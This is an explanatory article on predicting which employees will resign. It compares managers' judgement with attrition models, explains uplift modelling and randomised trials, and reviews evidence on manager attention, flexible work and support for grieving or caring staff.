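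The figure could also come from a sample with about as many leavers as stayers, since the article says the research was based largely on people's recollections of past departures. If the formula caught 80% of leavers and wrongly flagged 20% of stayers in a workforce where 9% quit, only about 28% of the people it flagged would leave.

SHRM's *Linking Theory + Practice* recommends averaging the 13 ratings for each employee and treating the top third as most at risk, while accepting that many of them won't quit. Among the 193 funeral-home employees, this would flag about 64. Even if all 17 leavers were in the top third, about 47 of those flagged would have stayed.

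### Would a grieving employee get a high score?

Grief or exhaustion from caring for someone could produce many of the 13 behaviours. Productivity, effort, focus, enthusiasm and interest in customers can all fall after a death. Carers often have to leave work early, and someone whose mother is dying may not want to commit to a project that ends next spring. Complaints about the supervisor are harder to explain this way.

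Suppose a manager gives an employee a 4 for each of those seven behaviours and an average rating of 1.7 for the rest. The employee's overall score will be about 1.2 points above average. If her chance of quitting would otherwise be 5%, the study's estimate would put it at about 35%, whether or not she is thinking of leaving.

Gardner and colleagues didn't test the list on staff who were grieving or caring for someone, so nobody knows how often it would be wrong about them. They also told the students not to describe jobs they had left to follow a relocating partner, and removed answers such as "Spouse had career change" because these were events, not behaviours. That was reasonable for a study of behaviour, but it means the list mainly describes people who gradually disengage from a job.

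The office manager would have scored low in February, because she liked her job and nothing had happened yet. By the third week of March she might have scored high. Her manager would have known why by then, but an average of 13 ratings doesn't show the reason. The individual ratings are more useful, because someone who has lost focus and leaves early but never complains about the job may have trouble at home. Gardner told Canadian HR Reporter that people who stay also come in late and take sick days, so neither is a reliable sign of quitting.

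### No direct contest between managers and models

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing how accurately managers and an attrition model predict resignations among the same employees. Brian Kropp's view that such systems are better than a manager's guess is plausible given the selection research, but it remains an opinion.

The funeral-home study comes closest because it includes some ordinary personnel facts. Age had a correlation of −0.32 with quitting, so younger staff left more often. This correlation was as strong as that for the 13 behaviours and slightly stronger than that for the managers' expectations. An employer could have predicted quitting about as well by sorting staff by age, although acting on such a list could lead to age discrimination.

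The managers' expectations had an AUC of about 0.75, by a rough conversion that assumes bell-shaped scores, compared with 0.65 for the NHS trust's model. The two methods would have to be tested on the same people to show which is better. The funeral home employees may have been easier to predict than hospital staff, since age alone had an AUC of about 0.80 there by the same conversion. There were also so few leavers that the managers' AUC could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9.

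Managers could improve a model even if their own forecasts were worse. In the funeral homes, adding the behaviour ratings to the personnel facts and the managers' expectations raised a rough measure of fit from 0.24 to 0.28. The gain is small, but it suggests managers noticed something that wasn't in the personnel files.

It wouldn't be difficult to compare managers' predictions properly with the model's. On the day the model runs, each manager would write down the percentage chance that each team member will leave within six months, without seeing the model's scores, and note any fact behind an unusually high or low estimate. The employer would also have to record what it did to keep each person, or it couldn't tell a false alarm from a case where it had persuaded someone to stay. After six months, it could compare the accuracy of the managers, the model and a combination of the two.

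### Why managers often don't know

Many of the carers in Austin and Heyes's survey hadn't told their line manager about their caring role. Managers can therefore be unaware of much that the database leaves out.

Managers of large teams find it harder to judge each person accurately. Gardner and colleagues base their theory on research showing that observers need regular contact with a person to judge their personality accurately. The funeral homes had about eight full-time staff on average. A manager who spends half an hour with each of eight people every fortnight needs four hours. With 40 people, the manager would need 20 hours, a quarter of their working time, which few could spare.

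Remote work probably affects some kinds of knowledge more than others. A manager on a video call can't easily see that someone leaves early or has stopped chatting to coworkers, but can still notice a missed deadline. An employee who trusts her manager can share personal news, such as a health problem, as easily by phone as in person. Gardner and colleagues didn't test remote teams, so this is a guess. They do suggest that coworkers may see behaviour that an employee hides from the boss.

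Managers also get little practice at predicting departures. If 10% of staff resign each year, the manager of a team of eight will see about eight resignations in a decade. If 19% of resignations begin with a personal event, as Holtom and Inderrieden found, only one or two of those eight would. A model can learn from thousands of departures, though even those may include too few that follow a rare event such as a stroke.

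Managers also don't always find out why someone left. At the American university studied in *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover* (Campion, 1991), supervisors had to choose one reason for each departure from a list of 19. Campion found such records deficient and cites earlier research in which personnel files didn't always match former employees' accounts. If a supervisor ticks "personal" for a nurse who had also asked for different shifts and not got them, the next model will be trained on a record that leaves out the shifts.

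Favouritism can distort what managers notice. In a separate sample of 158 managers from various industries, Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of −0.52 between the behaviour ratings and how much the manager liked the employee. They had expected almost no relationship. They suggest that the behaviours may make managers like people less, but a manager may also judge a disliked employee more harshly and overlook the same signs in a favourite. If so, the manager would raise false alarms about disliked employees and be surprised when a favourite resigned. The study can't separate these explanations because the same manager gave both ratings at the same time.

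Managers are in the worst position to predict a departure when they are the reason for it. One of the 13 behaviours is complaining more about the supervisor, and in this study the supervisor usually had to report it. Employees have good reason to hide such complaints from their supervisor. SHRM describes an operations manager who hadn't been open with his director about his difficulties. She had a "very bombastic style" and intimidated most of his staff. When she read his resignation letter, she berated him in front of everyone and told him to clear his desk by the end of the day. He later wondered whether he should have told her more, but doubted it would have made any difference.

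## Why a high risk score does not show whom to help

Even a perfect forecast of who will resign, whether from a model or a manager, would not tell an employer what to do about it. Some people will leave whatever the employer offers, while others would stay for a small change in their hours. What matters is how much difference a particular action would make to a particular person. Statisticians call this uplift:

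uplift = chance of leaving without the action − chance of leaving with it

Suppose a hospital can let only 100 nurses choose their own shifts. It could offer this to nurses with a 60% chance of leaving, many of whom have already accepted other jobs, or to nurses with a 25% chance, many of whom are struggling with the rota.

| Nurses' risk score | Chance of leaving with the offer | Uplift | Nurses kept per 100 offers |
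|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 2 points | 2 |
| 25% | 10% | 15 points | 15 |

If the hospital ranks nurses by risk, it makes its offers to those with a 60% risk of leaving and keeps two people, when it could have kept 15 in the 25% group. If each departure costs £12,000, the top of the NHS SBS range, the offers save £24,000 in the 60% group and £180,000 in the 25% group. At £500 each, the offers cost £50,000, so the hospital would lose £26,000 by following the ranking.

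Risk scores still have some use, because nobody's uplift can be larger than their risk. If a nurse really has a 3% chance of leaving, no action can lower it by more than three percentage points, and an expensive one would probably be wasted on her. An accurate score can therefore rule out people at low risk, but it can't show which of the others would respond to help.

### Why employers need to randomise

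Nobody can observe one person's uplift, because a nurse either gets the offer or doesn't. *Uplift Regression* (2019) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The usual solution is to choose at random who gets the offer. If enough people take part, those who get it and those who don't will be similar on average in everything else, including facts that nobody recorded, such as whether they have a sick parent. The difference between the two groups' leaving rates then estimates the average uplift.

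Finding out who responds best takes a further step. *Boosting algorithms for uplift modeling* (Sołtys and Jaroszewicz, 2018) explains that an uplift model needs two sets of training data, one from people who received the action and one from people who didn't. The simplest method fits a separate risk model to each set, scores everyone with both models and subtracts one score from the other, so the result contains the errors of both. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, who worked on customer campaigns, warn that estimates for individuals vary a good deal and that the models with the best ranking statistics often aren't the best ones to use in practice.

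Detecting small effects also requires very large trials. An employer needs about 100 people in each half of a trial to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a fall from 25% to 10%, but about 9,500 in each half to detect a fall from 60% to 58%.

Records of past retention offers are a poor substitute for a trial because managers didn't make those offers at random. Suppose they gave bonuses to 100 people who had a 40% chance of leaving, and the bonus lowered it to 30%. The other 900 employees had a 7% chance. In the records, 30% of the people with a bonus left, compared with 7% of everyone else, so a useful bonus seems to have made people about four times as likely to leave. Something like this probably happened with the retention payments at the Italian financial company. A bonus with no effect can also seem to work if managers give it to favourites who never meant to leave. Analysts can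 adjust for differences that are in the data, but not for what only the manager knew.

*The effectiveness of employee retention through an uplift modeling approach* (2020) applied an uplift model to HR data and found that pay and recognition reduced turnover on average, while training and flexibility did not. The study apparently didn't randomise any of these, so flexible hours could look useless because the people who ask for them have the most to cope with at home.

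More recently, *Enhancing Employee Retention* (Tang, Gu and Kelkar, 2025) used causal methods to measure how factors such as overtime and stock options affect attrition. The data came from IBM's fictional workforce, so no employer could test the results by cutting these employees' overtime and seeing whether they stayed.

### Trials with customers

The best-known evidence that risk and uplift differ comes from marketing, where companies try to stop customers from cancelling. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) analysed two randomised trials. A membership organisation in North America sent some members a gift with their renewal notice, and a phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza used the customers' past behaviour to work out who had responded.

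According to Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2021), the trials covered more than 14,000 customers and found little correlation between a customer's risk of leaving and their response. At the phone company, the time since a customer's last activity predicted leaving but not whether the offer worked. Data usage did predict whether it worked. In another example, based on a real organisation, a gift made recent visitors more likely to renew but put off members who hadn't visited for a long time, perhaps by reminding them how little they used their membership.

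Choosing customers by their likely response instead of their risk would have reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*. Ascarza calculated these figures from the trial data; the companies didn't test the two methods against each other. The calculation is still reasonable because the trials assigned the offer at random, and that holds for whichever customers an analyst picks out afterwards.

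Uplift can also be negative. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* describes an earlier trial with 65,000 mobile phone users in South America. A company contacted customers to encourage them to switch plans, and the share who left rose from 6% to 10%. Ascarza, who worked on this trial too, thinks the contact made some people notice how much they were spending.

However, risk lists sometimes work. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* reports a trial in which a phone company listed a random subset of its likely leavers for a call. This lowered their chance of leaving by 1.9 percentage points from 17.2%, or about one customer kept for every 53 on the list. The result doesn't show whether calls to other customers would have done better. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* gives more direct evidence for ranking customers by the effect of an offer. In two field experiments,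 a method that ranked customers by how much an offer would change their behaviour and spending, after subtracting the offer's cost, made more profit than competing models.

Employees differ from customers, though. A phone customer who gets free credit seldom knows who else got it and has little reason to wonder why it was offered. Employees see their manager every day, talk with colleagues about what they notice and form opinions about the manager's intentions.

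### The closest test on employees

Gardner and colleagues suggested a trial that would measure uplift among employees. An employer would predict who was likely to leave and randomly split those people into two halves. It would give one half something meant to keep them, such as a pay rise or a "stay interview" (a conversation about what would make them stay), and leave the other half alone. The number who left from the second half would show whether the predictions were right, and the difference in departures between the halves would show whether the help worked.

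Published trials of exactly this design are hard to find, perhaps partly because the groups would be small. In the invented workforce of 1,000, the model flags 240 people, so each half would have 120. If 25% of one half left and 15% of the other, the estimated uplift would be 10 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The trial would also leave out the 760 people the model did not flag, some of whom might respond better. And few managers would agree to decide by lot whether someone whose mother is dying gets leave, although an employer could fairly randomise the order in which it holds routine conversations.

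Wu and Liu (2021), in *Managerial Attention, Employee Attrition, and Productivity*, describe a six-month trial at a Chinese spa chain in 2019. They divided 157 stores, with more than 10,000 workers in total, into three groups. In two of the groups, managers received a weekly list of workers and spoke privately with each for 15 to 20 minutes. In the "directed" stores, the list consisted of the workers with the lowest scores in the previous week's mood survey, who were more likely to quit. In the "random" stores, the workers were chosen at random. The third group of stores carried on as before.

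About 13% of workers left in a typical month. Compared with the stores that changed nothing, monthly attrition fell by 1.6 percentage points in the random stores and by 0.8 points in the directed stores. The 0.8-point drop is small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance too, since it is not much bigger than the likely error in either figure, so these results do not show that talking to the people most at risk is a mistake.

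Wu and Liu don't think the gap, if real, arose because the unhappiest workers had already decided to leave. Prompt conversations with workers who had been upset were associated with less quitting. The directed conversations also reduced stress and improved mental health, but the random ones did not. Liu told the Rotman School of Management that a manager's attention does more good when an employee's morale is low.

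Wu and Liu attribute the result to how workers judged their managers' motives. A manager who talks only to unhappy people may seem to care mainly about the team's results. In a later survey of 4,031 people, 55% of those asked about a conversation at a random time thought the manager would be acting out of genuine care, compared with 47% of those asked about a conversation when they were down or unproductive. The difference is modest and the question was hypothetical, so the survey supports the explanation but does not prove it.

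The spa trial therefore doesn't repeat Ascarza's finding. The workers at highest risk may have benefited from a conversation at least as much as anyone, and any problem lay in how the conversation looked. Past turnover was also a good guide to where conversations would help. They reduced monthly attrition by 2.9 points in stores where past turnover had been above the median. An employer might do well to start with the sites where turnover is highest and have managers there talk to everyone. But annual turnover in this workforce was above 100%, and the trial measured risk with a mood survey, so the result may not apply to hospital nurses scored by a machine-learning model.

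### How a flag changes the data

An employer's response to the scores can make a model look better or worse than it is. In the invented workforce, 60 of the 240 flagged employees were going to leave. The table shows what the employer would find at the end of the year if managers persuaded 20 of those 60 to stay, or if managers treated flagged employees so badly that another 20 of them left.

| What managers do with the flags | Flagged people who leave | Precision | Recall |
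|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 25% | 60% |
| Persuade 20 leavers to stay | 40 | 17% | 50% |
| Drive out 20 stayers | 80 | 33% | 67% |

The model's precision falls when flagged employees are persuaded to stay, because they count as false alarms. It rises when flagged employees are driven away, because they count as correct predictions. An employer that judged the system by its precision would therefore scrap it when it helped and approve of it when it did harm.

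The next model learns from these records. If flexible hours kept 20 nurses with long commutes, nurses with long commutes will seem likely to stay in the new data, so their scores will fall. Managers may then stop offering the hours, and the nurses may start leaving again. If managers had instead denied training to flagged staff and some of them had then left, the new model would give similar people even higher scores.

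Recording every action lets analysts see which flagged employees received attention. Hiding a random share of the scores from managers is a better check. Employees whose scores stay hidden get the attention they would have had anyway, so their leaving rate shows how accurate the model is. Comparing that rate with the rate among employees with similar scores that managers saw shows whether the flags help or harm.

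### What happens to people with a flag

The idea that managers might drive flagged people out is mostly conjecture. In an article for SHRM, the HR analyst Ben Eubanks warns that managers may not offer a training course to someone they expect to lose, even though development opportunities keep many people loyal. Helen Poitevin of Gartner says that a manager "can never un-know" who has been flagged, and asks whether it will affect every later decision about that person. Another analyst, George LaRocque, fears that untrained managers will put people on the spot and push them into leaving. These people know the industry and their opinions are plausible, but none of them offers measurements.

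Gardner and colleagues found a link between signs of quitting and a manager's dislike of the employee, which could lead to worse treatment. But they also cite research in which managers who expected to lose someone worked to keep that person. They suggest that employers offer more autonomy, flexibility or a bonus to people worth keeping. For the others, they suggest looking early for a successor, reassigning valuable clients and taking steps to protect company assets.

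Such precautions may be sensible when an employee is about to join a competitor. But if managers in the invented workforce moved clients away from all 240 flagged employees, 180 people who had no plans to leave would lose clients too, and losing good clients is a fair reason to look for another job.

Personal circumstances can produce that kind of mistake. In LaRocque's example, an employee going through a difficult time moves in with a friend or relative, which adds 30 minutes to her commute. The model counts the longer commute as a sign that she will leave. If her manager then passes her over for training, she loses a career opportunity because of a temporary problem at home.

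Poitevin and LaRocque both recommend reporting risk for groups instead of naming individuals. This removes most of the danger to people who would have been flagged, and it suits changes that apply to a whole ward, such as a new rota. Nobody then gets help because of their own score, but that is a loss only if the score would have led to the right kind of help.

### One score, three causes

Three nurses each have a risk score of 30%. One has seen the same job advertised elsewhere for more money, one can't stand her supervisor, and one has a father who is dying. The table gives invented uplifts, the percentage points by which each of three hospital actions would raise a nurse's chance of staying.

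| Why she might leave | Pay rise | New supervisor | Leave and shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better pay elsewhere | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| A bad supervisor | 3 | 18 | 2 |
| A dying father | 1 | 0 | 15 |

With 100 nurses of each kind, a pay rise for all 300 would keep 19 of them, while matching the action to the cause would keep 48. The risk score can't help with the matching because it is the same for everyone, and the listed factors might be the same too.

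A randomised trial could mislead the hospital here as well. If the hospital tested the pay rise on a mixed group like this, the average uplift would be about six points, and it might decide that pay hardly matters, even though it matters a great deal to a third of the nurses. An uplift model could find those nurses if the data included some sign of the cause, such as a salary well below the local rate. It would have more trouble finding the nurses whose fathers are dying, because the data is less likely to show that.

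The standard response to a flag is a conversation with the line manager, and whether that helps also depends on why the employee might leave. It may be what the nurse with the dying father needs, especially if the manager can arrange leave that week. But the nurse who can't stand her supervisor would be talking to the person she wants to get away from. Wu and Liu suggest that a conversation might even make an unhappy worker more likely to quit if the manager doesn't deal with the problem.

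The office manager had a score of 6% on 1 March, so a list ranked by risk would have put her near the bottom. Suppose her father's stroke raised her real chance of leaving to 60%, and a month of working from his house would have lowered it to 30%. Her uplift would then have been 30 percentage points, twice that of the nurses who wanted to choose their shifts. The manager she had phoned was the only person at work who could have known this.

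## What managers can do to keep people, and what works

When the office manager phoned on 3 March about the stroke, her manager had some say over her hours, her workload, where she worked and how long she could be away. These would largely decide whether she could keep her job.

### Five kinds of help

The office manager's own manager would first have to listen to what had happened, then change her hours, approve leave and plan her return to normal work. A fifth task, repairing a working relationship, wouldn't help the office manager but might keep the nurse who can't stand her supervisor. Software can do part of each task.

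| Kind of help | What software can do | What usually takes a person |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing what has happened | Remind the manager to check in; offer a private form | Being someone the employee is willing to tell |
| Changing hours or workload | Find shifts that fit; show who could cover | Deciding which work can wait; asking colleagues to do more |
| Granting leave | Check eligibility; book the dates; adjust pay | Making an exception when the rules don't fit |
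| Repairing a working relationship | Arrange a meeting; record what people agreed | Hearing both sides; moving someone to another team |
| Planning a return | Schedule reviews; increase hours in steps | Judging how much the person can manage that week |

The last column describes how most employers work now, and some of it could change. Current language models can hold a sympathetic conversation and redraw a rota in seconds. An employer could also let software approve up to five days' leave for anyone who asks, so that staff don't have to wait when their manager is on holiday.

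Discretion is harder to hand over to software, because rules about leave tend to fail in unusual cases. In *The Impact of Suicide Bereavement on Educational and Occupational Functioning*, bereaved adults describe employers and universities that gave compassionate leave only to close relatives, or only to people who produced a copy of the death certificate. Software that checks eligibility would apply those rules every time, as would a strict HR officer. The fault is in the rules, but a manager with the power to make exceptions could still give leave to someone whose best friend has died.

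Rules can't create trust. Many of the carers who had told nobody at work thought that speaking up wouldn't change anything. Seeing a manager help a colleague might persuade them otherwise, but a form on the staff website is unlikely to.

### A letter to store managers

The best evidence that managers can reduce resignations by paying more attention to their staff comes from a grocery chain in an eastern EU country. *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov, 2020) reports a 16-month trial in the chain's 238 stores, which had about 7,700 workers. Most of the staff were cashiers on or near the minimum wage, and about 6% of the cashiers quit in a typical month. Half of those who left did so within five months of starting, often abruptly.

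On 1 September 2015 the chief executive and the head of HR sent the managers of 60 randomly chosen stores a letter explaining what turnover was costing the company and asking them to "do what you can" to reduce it. The executives suggested talking to employees, training new recruits properly and listening to their problems, but offered no bonus and set no target.

In another 60 stores, managers received materials to inform staff about careers in the company, which did not mention turnover. Managers of 59 stores received both the letter and these materials, and the remaining 59 stores carried on as before. The table shows the share of cashiers who quit each month in the unchanged stores, and the estimated effect of the letter in percentage points.

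| Period | Unchanged stores | Letter only | Letter and career materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–November 2015 | 6.7% | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| December–February | 7.1% | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| March–May 2016 | 7.7% | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| June–September | 8.5% | −0.1 | +0.6 |

For nine months, the letter cut quits by about a fifth to a quarter. Each figure in the table is fairly imprecise, but across all the stores that got the letter, the quit rate over those months was on average 1.6 percentage points lower, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect had disappeared by the summer. At the end of September 2016 the company sent a reminder to a random half of these stores, and in October their quit rate was 2.5 percentage points below the 6.1% in the unchanged stores. The stores without a reminder showed no drop. The second effect faded even faster than the first, but it makes it much less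 likely that the first was due to chance.

The managers seem mainly to have talked to people. Four months into the trial, a research assistant phoned them to ask whether they had done anything to reduce quitting. Of those who had received only the letter, 56% used words such as "attention", "care" or "talk", compared with 28% of managers in the unchanged stores. One manager had gone to the home of an employee with an alcohol problem and suggested medical treatment. A manager in an unchanged store said that the quit rate was "the workers' fault, not mine". Very few managers said they had reorganised shifts or changed how they hired.

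Friebel and colleagues report that managers who got only the letter spent about 20 more minutes a day on staff matters and about 19 fewer with customers. The study's detailed estimate of the extra time on staff matters is 26 minutes, with a wide margin of error. Sales did not change. The researchers think that keeping experienced cashiers helped sales, but that the managers' absence from the shop floor hurt them about as much. It is also possible that losing fewer cashiers does little for a grocer's sales.

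The average store had about 19 cashiers, so the letter prevented roughly three resignations per store in nine months. At 20 to 26 extra minutes per working day, preventing each resignation took roughly 20 to 27 hours of a manager's time, worth perhaps €110 to €150 at the managers' average pay. Friebel and colleagues put the cost of a resignation at about €1,470. Most of that is lost profit, which they inferred from lower profits in months with more quits. The unchanged sales are a reason to doubt that part of the estimate. But about €250 is staff time spent on paperwork, recruitment and training, so the extra attention probably paid for itself even without counting lost profit.

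The effect probably faded because nobody rewarded the managers for keeping employees. Their bonuses still depended mainly on sales and wasted stock. Ten managers from stores that received the letter moved to other stores during the trial's first ten months, and only one of those moves was a promotion. Four went to smaller stores, which is a demotion in this company.

### Did the managers know whom to talk to?

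Friebel and colleagues think that managers used their own knowledge to focus on the cashiers most likely to leave, such as new recruits and people with private problems. Their surveys offer some support. For example, people who read notes of the phone calls were more likely to judge that managers who received the letter had talked more to particular groups of workers. Satisfaction among cashiers overall did not improve, which one would expect if only a few of them got the extra attention.

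The evidence is indirect, though. The executives had said in their letter that new recruits were the most likely to leave, and had asked managers to listen to people's problems, so the managers may have been following instructions as much as using their own knowledge. The letter worked better in small stores and under managers with longer service, who probably knew their staff better. It had no effect in stores where a new manager took over. The new managers would have known less about the cashiers, but they may also never have seen the letter.

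The trial shows that ordinary managers, with no risk scores and no extra money, could prevent a fair number of resignations for as long as they thought the company cared about turnover. It used no algorithm, so it does not compare managers with models. Risk scores might have helped these managers choose whom to talk to, or they might have added little to the fact that new cashiers leave most often.

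### How much difference a good manager makes

*People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards* (Hoffman and Tadelis, 2018) examines more lasting differences between managers. It uses 27 months of data on more than 1,000 managers and 10,000 employees at a large American technology company. Each year, employees said whether they agreed with six statements about their manager, such as that the manager was trustworthy, coached them regularly and kept the team positive in difficult conditions. A manager's score was the average share of employees who agreed.

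About 2.0% of employees would leave each month under a manager rated at the 10th percentile, compared with about 0.8% under one at the 90th, or roughly 60% fewer. Over a year, about 21 in every 100 employees would leave under the lower-rated manager and about nine under the higher-rated one. These figures include dismissals, but better-rated managers also had fewer resignations.

The 60% figure depends on a correction for noise in the survey. If one manager scored ten points above another in the first year, the gap in the second year was on average less than four points. Hoffman and Tadelis therefore used each manager's score from one year's survey to filter out chance variation in the other year's score. Without this correction, the difference in departures would be only about 25%. A company that used a single survey to identify its good managers would often pick the wrong ones.

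Something else, such as an exciting project, may also have made people both rate their manager highly and stay. Hoffman and Tadelis checked this by looking at new recruits, whose opinions could not have affected the manager's earlier score. The estimated effect on all departures was about as large as before but just missed statistical significance. When they added people who had changed manager, the effect was smaller and again not statistically significant. In both checks, however, better managers clearly had fewer resignations that the company regretted.

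Most of the benefit appeared between seven and twelve months after an employee got a new manager. The letter to the grocery stores worked much faster, but most of those managers already knew their staff. A company that reorganises its teams every year may never get much benefit from its good managers. The results don't show whether training can turn a poor manager into a good one.

### Flexible work and supportive supervisors

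The Work, Family and Health Network, a group of American researchers, included training for supervisors in a broader programme. Moen, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *Can a Flexibility/Support Initiative Reduce Turnover Intentions and Exits?*, tested it with 977 people in the IT division of a large company. They randomly assigned 56 groups of staff to the programme or to the usual arrangements. Employees in the programme could choose when and where they worked without a manager's approval, as long as they met their deadlines. Supervisors learned how to show support for people's family and personal lives. Employees attended eight hours of sessions, and managers attended another four.

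Over almost three years, 7.6% of the people in the programme resigned (about 37 people), compared with 11.3% of the others (about 55). After adjusting for how long each person was at risk of resigning, the resignation rate was 40% lower in the programme. The company announced a merger in the middle of the trial, and intentions to quit rose in the groups with the usual arrangements but stayed flat in the programme.

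However, the company laid off more of the people in the programme (7.2%) than of the others (4.7%). This may have been chance, and the researchers' method allows for the fact that people who are laid off can no longer resign. But it means that about 85% of the people in the programme were still with the company at the end, compared with 84% of the others. The programme seems to have made people want to stay, but it hardly changed how many did in this company.

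The trial can't separate the effects of flexibility and supervisor training because the programme combined them. In *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, Bloom, Han and Liang (2024) changed only where people worked. They ran a six-month trial with 1,612 graduate employees of Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. People born on odd-numbered days could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the rest came to the office all week.

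| Employees | Quit with five days in the office | Quit with two days at home |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| Women | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| Men | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Non-managers | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| Managers | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Commute over 90 minutes a day | 6.0% | 2.9% |

Quits fell by a third overall, or about one fewer for every 42 people given the option to work from home two days a week. The true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly five percentage points. The effects among men and managers could easily be zero. The result for people with long commutes falls just short of statistical significance, but it is plausible because two days at home cuts their travelling by two-fifths.

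In the follow-up, Bloom and colleagues found no sign that hybrid work harmed performance reviews or promotions over two years. They could not compare quitting rates for as long, because the company offered hybrid work to everyone after the trial. The trial therefore does not show whether the employees who stayed would still have been there a year later.

Studies of flexible work have found mixed effects on turnover. Moen, Kelly and Hill (2011), in *Does Enhancing Work-Time Control and Flexibility Reduce Turnover?*, found that staff at a corporate headquarters who had gained more control over their time had lower odds of leaving over eight months, though this was a natural experiment without random assignment. Dalton and Mesch (1990) found that flexible scheduling reduced absence among hourly paid office workers but had no effect on turnover.

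The Trip.com result suggests that keeping people does not always take a perceptive manager. Employees did not have to tell anyone about a sick parent or a difficult commute, and no manager had to judge whether they deserved help. Before the trial, managers expected hybrid work to lower their own productivity by 2.6% on average. Afterwards, they thought hybrid work had raised it by 1.0%. If the company had left the decision to individual managers, many might have refused hybrid work, even though it turned out to do no harm.

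Women gained the most from hybrid work but were less likely than men to volunteer when the company asked who wanted to start early. Bloom and colleagues suggest women may have worried about how volunteering would affect their careers. Carers may have the same worry, since few formally ask for flexible working. An employer that offers flexibility to everyone will reach people who would never have asked for it.

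### What grieving employees and carers need

General flexibility, such as working from home two days a week, would not have been enough for the office manager, because her father lives three hours away and can't be left alone. She would have needed her manager to arrange something more.

There is some evidence that supportive supervisors especially help carers. *A Framework for Protecting and Promoting Employee Mental Health* describes a study of grocery workers in which training supervisors to support family life lowered employees' intentions to quit, especially among those whose work and family duties had conflicted most before the training. In a randomised trial that combined supervisor training with giving employees more control over their work, psychological distress fell most among those with caring duties. However, neither result is about actual resignations.

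The evidence on bereavement is thinner. *Toward compassionate workplaces* (Kukla, Lang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,127 workers in Germany about serious illness, death and grief at work. About 43% said they rarely or never got support from their manager, and 29% said they often did. Support from colleagues was more common. One respondent's boss insisted they return to work two days after their husband died.

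Kukla and colleagues conclude that employees mainly want understanding and empathy, while managers think more about formal measures such as leave. Their own figures suggest a weaker contrast. In their survey, 53% of respondents had at least sometimes wanted more help with working conditions, such as shorter hours or remote work, compared with 41% who had at least sometimes wanted more emotional support. A manager who is kind but doesn't change the workload would disappoint many people. Only 7% of those invited completed the survey, so the exact percentages may not hold for German workers in general.

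British surveys from the pandemic contain similar complaints. In *‘It was brutal. It still is’*, bereaved people describe pressure to return before they were ready and managers who were disappointed when a doctor's note extended their leave. Some needed more time off later and thought that better support soon after the death might have prevented this. Managers therefore have reason to plan the return carefully and check in again after a few months, when colleagues have stopped asking.

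Grieving people also want different things. In *Men's grief following pregnancy loss and neonatal loss*, a review of earlier research, most men who had lost a baby used work as a distraction and a way to cope. But in two of the studies, longer paid leave or later deadlines eased the burden. After a client dies, home care workers may prefer either paid time off or a new client quickly, according to *How Do Home Care Workers Experience A Client's Death, Professionally and Personally?* Software could offer both options and could probably prompt the person to choose. A manager who assumes that everyone needs two weeks at home will sometimes make things worse.

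These studies describe how people felt and what they wanted, so they can't show how many resignations better support would prevent. Kukla and colleagues say that research on what helps employees through illness and grief is still limited. Large trials would be difficult, because few people in any workforce lose a close relative in a given year. Employers don't need to wait for such trials, because they have reasons other than retention to treat grieving employees decently.

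### Does it matter that a person acts?

In June 2026 the trade publication Human Resources Online reported that employees were more likely to quit when AI made decisions about promotion and pay (*Employees more likely to quit when AI makes promotion and pay decisions*). The story was based on three experiments by Shin, Choi and Kim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Human Resource Management (HRM)*. Participants imagined that either an AI system or a human manager was deciding on their promotion or reviewing their performance. Nearly 700 people took part through an online research platform, according to an article from Choi's university (CUHK Business School's *Would you trust AI to decide your pay rise?*).

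Participants who imagined the AI said they would be more inclined to quit and less committed to the organisation. Shin and colleagues attribute this to "organisational dehumanisation", the feeling of being treated as part of a machine, with little regard for one's personal qualities. The reaction was stronger when the imagined workplace was friendly and cooperative, perhaps because people there expect their managers to know them.

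The experiments are decent evidence that people dislike the idea of an AI judging them, but weak evidence of how many would leave over it, because nobody had a real job at stake and nobody quit. They covered promotions and performance reviews and did not test pay, despite the headline.

People may also prefer AI when they distrust their boss. In a 2024 University of New Hampshire study, reported by the HR trade publication People Matters, workers were more likely to trust an AI's evaluation if they expected a human to be biased. A nurse who dislikes her supervisor might well prefer to have software decide her shifts.

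In other experiments, reported in *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (2026), employees saw outcomes as less fair when an algorithmic manager broke a transactional promise (one about a concrete exchange, such as pay for extra work) than when it broke a promise about the relationship. The effect was strongest when the software had no human-like traits. Adding such traits might soften the reaction, but the researchers warn that this could make it less clear who is accountable. Employees need to know whom to contact if, for example, a promised day off disappears from the rota.

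All of this research is about judging people or letting them down, which is very different from offering a week's leave to someone whose father is in hospital. The grocery trial comes closer to testing whether personal attention matters. In the stores with only the career materials, managers mostly passed on information, which software could have done. Quits in those stores fell by an estimated 10% to 20%, but the drop could have been chance. The researchers estimated that an average cashier had a 55% chance of staying for the first nine months of the trial in those stores, compared with 58% in the stores with the letter. The gap is small and only weakly significant, and the two messages also differed in content, so the trial can't establish whether personal attention matters.

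An employer could test more directly whether it matters that help comes from a manager, by offering the same flexible hours through an automatic message in some teams and through managers in others. Without that trial I can only guess, but the evidence so far suggests that the answer depends on the kind of help. Letting employees work two days a week at home worked as a standard benefit. Visiting an employee with an alcohol problem was different because the visit itself showed that the manager cared what happened to him.

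### When leaving is the better outcome

The polling company Gallup found that 42% of leavers called their exit preventable. This is their own untested opinion, given after they had left. A person who says that a pay rise would have been enough might have taken it and left three months later. Another might have stayed for shorter hours but never thought to ask, and so says that nothing could have kept them. The figure suggests that many leavers felt their employer hadn't tried, but it doesn't measure how many resignations an employer could prevent.

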